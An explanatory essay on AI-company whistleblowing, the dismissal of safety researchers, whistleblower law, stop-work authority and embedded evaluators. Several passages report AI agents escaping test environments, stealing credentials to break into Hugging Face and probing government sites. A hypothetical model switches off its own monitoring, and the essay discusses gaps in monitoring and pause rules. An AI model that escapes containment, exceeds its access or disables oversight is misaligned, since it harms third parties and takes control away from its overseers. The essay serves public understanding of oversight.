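OpenAI also fired two researchers that spring for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on the team in charge of controlling future AI systems more capable than people. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, cautioned that the detailed account of his firing came from Aschenbrenner himself.

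Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security badly inadequate against foreign spies, and had received a formal warning after sharing it with directors. The company later dismissed him over a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal practice and that he had removed anything sensitive. When he asked what had been confidential, he was told it was a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI replied that the concerns he had raised internally did not lead to his dismissal. It also disputed his description of its security and said that, before he joined, it had dealt with the incident he mentioned and told the board about it.

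Both accounts could be partly true. When an employee has annoyed managers by going to the board and has also sent a document outside the company, the managers have two possible reasons for a dismissal but can comfortably state only the second. Aschenbrenner's story also shows that having employees edit their own documents is a weak safeguard, since he and OpenAI disagreed about which line was sensitive.

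In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI break no law. They asked companies to:

1. stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
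2. create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
3. let employees raise such concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets; and
4. not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because it leaves employees to judge whether the other channels have failed. The signatories limited it by saying that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily. If companies met the second demand properly, employees would seldom need the fourth, since an independent expert could examine the evidence without anyone publishing it.

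### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's next dispute with its safety staff centred on contact with independent experts. In July 2026 the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

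OpenAI had dismissed all three by October 1. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal sources who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

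The researchers gave three different accounts. Korbak said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He was told verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

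Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. The executive's messages were mixed with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She said she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He said he had coordinated this with directors and top executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. In his view, the company dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

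On October 8 Korbak and colleagues published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking to The Information. They also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board, and said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them. They wrote that the suddenness of the dismissals was "chilling the open culture" at the company, because employees no longer knew what might get them fired. They asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable, to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to give outside evaluators a place inside the company.

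OpenAI answered the next day that the three researchers had violated clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no specific examples.

Later that month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of passing model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The article adds that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt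 were set to delete messages automatically. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissal of three employees they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives had replied that the tests needed to move fast so the models could ship on time.

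That same day, Constantin notes, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the events with its new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the two employees, though a replay is an easier test because the people who built the monitors already knew about the break-in. The case also shows why some employees want to talk to outsiders, since these two had used the internal channel and executives had put the schedule first.

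### What the dispute is about

The two sides disagree on most of the important points, but nobody disputes that OpenAI brought METR in, that Korbak was supposed to talk to it, or that Wang opened an email meant for an executive.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Were the rules clear? | Yes | Some were still being written during the investigation |
| Did secrets leave the company? | It reportedly suspected that model designs did | No confidential information did |
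| Did safety concerns play a part? | No | Balesni believes they were the reason |
| Did the three have a fair chance to answer? | It calls its investigation thorough | Nobody raised the alleged board memo with them |

The dispute may be about what the employees said, whom they told or who knew about it. Talking to METR can't by itself explain the case against Korbak, because OpenAI had asked METR to investigate and made him its contact. Talking to Greenblatt is different, because an invitation to METR doesn't extend to every safety researcher. OpenAI has not publicly said which conversations it objected to.

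The content of the messages is harder to judge because the two sides use different words. OpenAI accuses the researchers of mishandling "sensitive" information, and they deny sharing "confidential" information. Both statements could be true. An engineer might describe a design so generally that she thinks she has revealed nothing confidential, while her employer thinks a competitor could guess the rest. Only someone who has seen the messages can settle this, and some of the messages may no longer exist.

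The deleted messages matter because an employer that lets staff talk to outsiders may reasonably want to be able to check later what they said. But automatic deletion is weak evidence of a leak, because people who worry about spies use it too. Sutskever's 2023 email about Altman, for example, was set to disappear in order to prevent a leak. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of safety researchers who don't leak secrets turn on automatic deletion, and 90% of those who do. If OpenAI had thought someone 10% likely to be leaking, finding that they used it should have raised that only to about 14%.

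The reports so far suggest that OpenAI objected at least partly to conversations it couldn't check. If so, it could have prevented much of the dispute by publishing a rule, for example that employees may discuss certain subjects with named outsiders as long as they keep the messages. Balesni says that senior people knew about his work, but they could have known he was negotiating with other companies without knowing what he told them.

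OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish its evidence, including the researchers' privacy and the secrets it says it is protecting. But its silence has the same drawback as the old board's silence about Altman. Employees who don't know what the three researchers did can't tell whether they are at risk too, and the cautious ones will stop talking to outsiders altogether. A reviewer whom both sides accept could examine the evidence instead. The company announced a formal agreement with METR in November, so one of the researchers' fears has not come true.

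### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, protects some AI company employees who report safety concerns. Companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations may not punish covered employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a *catastrophic risk*, or use contracts to stop them from doing so. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

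The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office also runs an online tool for anonymous reports. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report dangers that aren't illegal. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

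| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and serious dangers that a company fails to address |
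| To whom | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can act | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | People inside the company who can act, federal regulators or Congress |

SB 53 also requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. An employee who sues over a dismissal must show that the report contributed to it. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps employees in cases like Aschenbrenner's, where the employer might have had two reasons for the dismissal.

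These laws also partly distinguish warnings from leaks. Under the EU directive, people may reveal a trade secret if they reasonably believe that exposing a breach requires it. A 2016 American law protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. Neither would protect an employee who posted a secret online just because it seemed dangerous.

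SB 53 may do little for the three researchers. Their work probably makes them covered employees, but METR and Redwood are neither public authorities nor part of OpenAI, so the law doesn't protect conversations with them. The researchers also defend their conduct mainly as part of their jobs rather than as whistleblowing. They would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for raising a catastrophic risk with their managers.

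### A test result that the evaluator hasn't seen

In a hypothetical case, a researcher in San Francisco tests a new model and finds that it switches off its own monitoring in 9 of 100 trials. An earlier version did so once. The researcher notices that the folder of the company's outside evaluator contains only the earlier result, and she suspects that her manager is withholding the new one.

She should first ask him whether the evaluator has the September results. It is an ordinary question, and he may answer that he sent them separately. He may also say that the test was faulty and a colleague is repeating it. That could be true, but it doesn't justify hiding the result from an evaluator who could judge the fault. If he tells her to drop the subject, she has better grounds for suspicion.

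She is probably a covered employee under SB 53 because assessing such risks is her job. A result of 9 in 100 may not give her reasonable cause to believe that more than 50 people are in danger. But the law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, and her protection may depend on whether the manager broke this rule. He may have broken it if he told the evaluator that the folder held every relevant result. If he only left the result out, a breach is harder to show, at least until the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model.

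She could report to the company's anonymous channel or to the Attorney General. She should note the file's name and location but not take a copy home, because that would give the company a separate reason to dismiss her. A software engineer who just happened to come across the file is probably not covered by SB 53. California's general whistleblower law would still protect him if he reasonably suspected a violation of the law and told a public agency or a supervisor.

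She could also write to the AI Office in Brussels, but European employment protections would do little for someone who works in California. A colleague in the company's Paris office would be better protected. If the model is not yet on sale in Europe, the company could argue that the AI Act's exclusion for research and testing applies. Grassley's bill would help her if she thought the result showed a serious danger but no breach.

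None of these laws lists the evaluator among the people she may tell, although the evaluator is the person best able to judge the result. If she sends the result secretly, the company can call it a leak. If she writes only "ask for the September results", she reveals almost nothing a rival could use, but the evaluator learns that there is something to ask for. If the evaluator asks, the company must hand over the result or refuse, and the evaluator would learn something from a refusal too. Sending that message is still covert and legally unprotected. If her job includes meetings with the evaluator, it would be better to ask at one of them, with her manager present, whether they should go through the September results as well.

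### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements. The policy lets employees use an anonymous hotline or go to a government agency, and it forbids retaliation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities. The October 2024 version let staff anonymously report possible breaches to a designated officer, and in it the company promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. xAI's risk framework of August 2025 mentions protection for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Google relies on a general code of conduct, whose helpline and ban on retaliation cover every kind of misconduct.

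Anthropic's promise comes closest to meeting the first demand of the "Right to Warn" letter, but it protects criticism rather than confidential evidence. The word "imminent" narrows xAI's protection and may exclude the San Francisco researcher's result, which concerns a model that nobody outside the company uses yet. None of the four companies accepts the letter's fourth demand in these documents.

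The policies also do little to help an employee who works with outside experts every day. They cover where to send a complaint, but Korbak and Balesni needed to know what they could say in an ordinary conversation and whether they had to keep a record of it. A company could answer both questions on one page and add that any employee may tell an approved evaluator that a test result exists.

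## Standing powers to stop work and confidential oversight

A rule that lets employees talk to an outside evaluator gives them permission before they need it. Many factories and oil companies go further and let workers halt a job immediately. This is *standing authority*, power granted in advance to act without asking permission each time. It removes a common reason for secrecy, because a manager who disagrees can restart the job but can't prevent the halt.

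### The cord above the assembly line

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem, such as a bolt that won't tighten, pulls a cord above the workstation or, in newer plants, presses a button. A board lights up to show where the problem is, a tune plays and a team leader walks over. If the two of them solve it before the car reaches the end of that section, the leader cancels the signal and the line keeps moving. Otherwise the line stops until they do.

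Most pulls therefore cause very little disruption. In a Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant, Mishina (1992) reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that typically one of those stopped the line. A false alarm wastes a few seconds of the team leader's time.

Pulling the cord needs to cause little disruption because so many people can do it. If each of 300 workers has an independent 1% chance of pulling it for no good reason during a shift, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 95%. This is the unilateralist's curse again, but here it does almost no harm because a second person checks each alarm within a minute.

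How managers respond also affects whether people use the cord. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a closed GM plant in Fremont, California, and rehired most of its workers. Some of them told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 that under GM the line had almost never stopped, even when the cars had obvious faults. Under Toyota's methods, much the same workforce stopped the line and built cars with far fewer defects. Toyota also changed the training and the organization of the work, so the cord doesn't explain all of the improvement.

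A worker who pulls the cord acts alone and without permission, but openly. Everyone nearby sees the light, and the team leader can overrule the worker almost immediately.

### Why nobody stopped work on the Deepwater Horizon

American stop-work rules for offshore drilling, which took effect in 2013, let anyone on a rig halt a task that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Others must stop when told to, and the employer may not punish the person who spoke up. After a stoppage, even a false alarm, one designated person decides when work can resume and must put that decision in writing.

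Regulators wrote these rules after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010. But BP, which operated the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, already had stop-work policies. The federal offshore regulator's 2011 investigation report listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause.

The plainest warning came a few hours before the explosion. To check that cement had sealed the well, the crew released the pressure in the drill pipe and watched whether it returned. It kept returning, and finally reached 1,400 pounds per square inch. According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, someone explained this as a harmless "bladder effect", for which the commission found no support. The crew then repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no pressure there and carried on. People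 who have persuaded themselves that the work is safe will not use a right to stop it.

Fear may also have played a part. In a survey of the rig's crew a few weeks earlier, 46% of respondents thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. After the explosion, a young officer, Andrea Fleytas, sent a distress call, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the captain reprimanded her for doing it without authority. A crew member who might be reprimanded for calling for help from a burning rig is unlikely to stop expensive work over an odd gauge reading.

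Toyota's workers also get far more practice at stopping work. They pull the cord every day over small problems, whereas a roughneck who halts a well may be doing it for the first time, at great expense and in front of more experienced people. Companies can reduce the need for courage by specifying in advance when work must stop. If the rule had been to stop after any unexplained pressure, the crew would have had to explain the 1,400 pounds to someone onshore before continuing, even if nobody on the rig was worried.

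### What happened when the Federal Reserve began publishing transcripts

Stop-work rules suit dangers that one person can notice and another can quickly check. Deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive or rescue a bank takes longer, and the people responsible may speak more frankly in private. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat tested this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018).

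The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Staff taped its meetings to help write the minutes and kept typed transcripts going back to 1976, though members generally believed that no verbatim record was kept once the minutes were written. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, acknowledged the transcripts to Congress in October 1993, and the committee soon agreed to publish transcripts after five years. The earlier transcripts therefore show what members said when they didn't expect outsiders to read their exact words.

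Hansen and his colleagues compared about 150 meetings that Greenspan chaired between 1987 and 2006, before and after the change. A computer program identified topics by finding words that tended to occur together, then measured how much of each statement concerned each topic. The researchers also counted numbers, questions and interjections. Since much else changed in those years, they checked whether newer members changed more than longer-serving ones, on the theory that newcomers had more reputation to gain or lose.

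They found that newer members covered more topics and used more data in the part of the meeting on the state of the economy, which members could prepare for. But in the debate over interest rates, the newcomers joined in the back-and-forth less, and their mix of topics was closer to Greenspan's. The prospect of publication seems to have made them both better prepared and more conformist.

To judge which effect was larger, the researchers measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others discussed later. Newer members became more influential, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. But the study measured only what members said, and a richer discussion doesn't guarantee the right interest rate. An earlier study by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) was less encouraging, because it found that members voiced less disagreement with Greenspan's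 proposals after 1993.

The balance could also be different for a safety decision. A board about to approve a dangerous product needs the newcomer who asks an apparently stupid question, but the newcomer can easily hold it back if they expect to see it in print. The Fed's published minutes partly solve this problem by summarizing the arguments without naming who made them, so outsiders can judge the reasoning and members can still try out unpopular ideas.

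### Closed doors compared with no discussion

The committee's discussions before 1993, like the Fed's secret meeting of 1979, were closed to the public but not to its members, who could object to a decision before it took effect. A covert action that excludes fellow decision-makers lacks that protection. The Bank of England's secret loans of 2008 fall in between, because the three-member Transactions Committee could question them but most of the outside directors could not.

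The convention that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 met in secret for about four months. James Madison, who attended, later said that the delegates would never have agreed on a constitution if they had debated in public, because those who had taken public positions would have felt bound to keep them. The convention then published the full text, and elected state conventions debated it and could reject it. Directors who want to discuss a danger privately can follow this example by including everyone with a vote and submitting the result to a body that can reject it.

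### Two pauses at OpenAI and a delay at Anthropic

AI companies made several decisions to slow down in 2026, some more openly than others. The first followed OpenAI's discovery in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By July 30 Altman had said publicly that the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company gave details on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

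The second pause began after a research model escaped a restricted training environment on September 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause lasted from that day to October 1. But AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) says the decision to pause came hours after a September 25 disclosure about other incidents. The pause may have begun with a few runs and then widened, which would explain the different dates.

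Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

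| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, autumn | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's possible hacking ability | A research model reached the internet | A higher safety standard, with no incident |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | The start of pretraining |
| Length | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | September 20 to October 1 | At least six weeks, from November to January |
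| When the public heard | In general terms by July 30, with details on August 18 | By September 27 | November 30 |

Both companies are vague about who decided. OpenAI's August statement says "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and Amodei writes that "we recently decided". The employees who ran the training must have known as soon as it stopped, but neither statement says whether they or the directors took part in the decision. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a safety team could have ordered the halt or only a chief executive could.

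The public learned of all three decisions after the companies had made them. This seems acceptable for a pause, since a company that stops training its own model doesn't endanger anyone outside it. People have a stronger claim to be told before training resumes, because the restart exposes them to the danger. OpenAI's two-week pause was over by August 18, although OpenAI said its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller-scale training and testing continued.

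Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that slowdowns should be "predictable" and "verifiable" instead of ad hoc. OpenAI's August rules make them somewhat more predictable. Its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They are therefore expected to stop even when an alert is ambiguous, whereas the Deepwater Horizon crew took an ambiguous test as a reason to continue.

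The rule has weaknesses. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes after its monitors surface the activity, so an agent could have an hour to do damage. Teams that get many false alarms may also start to dismiss them too quickly. Someone also has to be able to carry out the order, which is presumably why OpenAI later built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. In September, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Some of the argument about a run's safety would then happen before the danger arises instead of after an alarm.

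Verifying that work has really stopped is harder. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a sham, but that depends on somebody at the company being willing to risk their job.

### A lawsuit over public support for slowing down

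Publicly explaining a slowdown can also get a company sued. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development.

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit production, but each company may decide on its own to slow down, even if its rivals then do the same. Public statements blur this distinction because they reach both citizens and rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve. A regulator could read that as a contribution to public debate, while a plaintiff could read it as an invitation to other companies. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*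 (Siddiqui, 2026), Altman had gone further at a staff meeting, where he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs.

The lawsuit contains only allegations, but it gives companies a reason not to explain why they are slowing down. A company that pauses without explanation leaves fewer statements for a plaintiff to quote, but employees, customers and legislators are then less able to judge whether the pause was justified. A secret agreement between companies would carry much greater legal risk, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise a company to pause on its own and issue a press release that reveals little.

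Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help if it distinguished discussing a danger from agreeing on a release date, though it wouldn't protect companies from every lawsuit.

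### Outside evaluators with desks inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can check claims that the public can't, including whether a delay is real. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish information that would help attackers or competitors. METR can examine that information and publish its conclusions.

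Anthropic can't veto the independent evaluators' conclusions, but it can remove confidential details, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). The first results are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe in general terms what was missing.

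Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The missing evidence wasn't necessarily alarming, since Anthropic says it removed information that could help other developers, which could include reassuring evidence. METR's disagreement with Anthropic is a better sign of its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

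OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its November 16 announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, describes agreements with four organizations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

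Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the assessors' access falls short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

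The approved list is the most worrying restriction. An employee with evidence against a manager can't use Apollo as a confidential channel, and after OpenAI's October dismissals few will want the company to know that they tried. The limits on publishing are easier to defend. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These rules keep unchecked rumours out of the reports, and a similar check might have helped the directors who relied on Sutskever's memo.

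*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay needs a fixed end date, as does an embargo on a software flaw.

### Whether companies can capture or ignore their evaluators

Evaluators depend on the company for access and may soften their reports to keep it. They eat lunch with the people they are assessing and may hope to work for them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A company can also accept a critical report without changing anything in response.

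Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and the history of those examiners offers some support for this objection. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the Fed fired her in 2012. In excerpts that ProPublica and *This American Life* published in 2014, her superiors sounded reluctant to confront the bank. Segarra said they had pressed her to change a critical finding, but the Fed denied this and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. Bank examiners also have legal authority that METR and Apollo lack.

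Defenders of embedded evaluators can reply that relying on outside testing is worse. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who is a little too friendly with the company may still see more than a harsh critic outside it. The right to publish also makes an evaluator's report harder to ignore, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows that an evaluator inside a company can use that right.

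The arrangement's design can reduce the remaining risk. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious findings. Regular reports help because an evaluator who is required to publish can do so without starting a dispute. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could discourage evaluators from using their work to win a job with the company they evaluate.

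Escalation is the hardest part, because a finding can reach the chief executive and go no further. A company could give its evaluators a limited version of Toyota's cord, which lets workers stop the assembly line. If evaluators reported a serious gap in the monitoring of a training run, the run would pause until named directors had answered in writing. Evaluators would sometimes be wrong, and a pause at a leading AI company costs far more than one on an assembly line. The company could limit that cost by requiring the directors to answer within two days and letting them overrule the evaluators, as long as the evaluators could make the overruling public.
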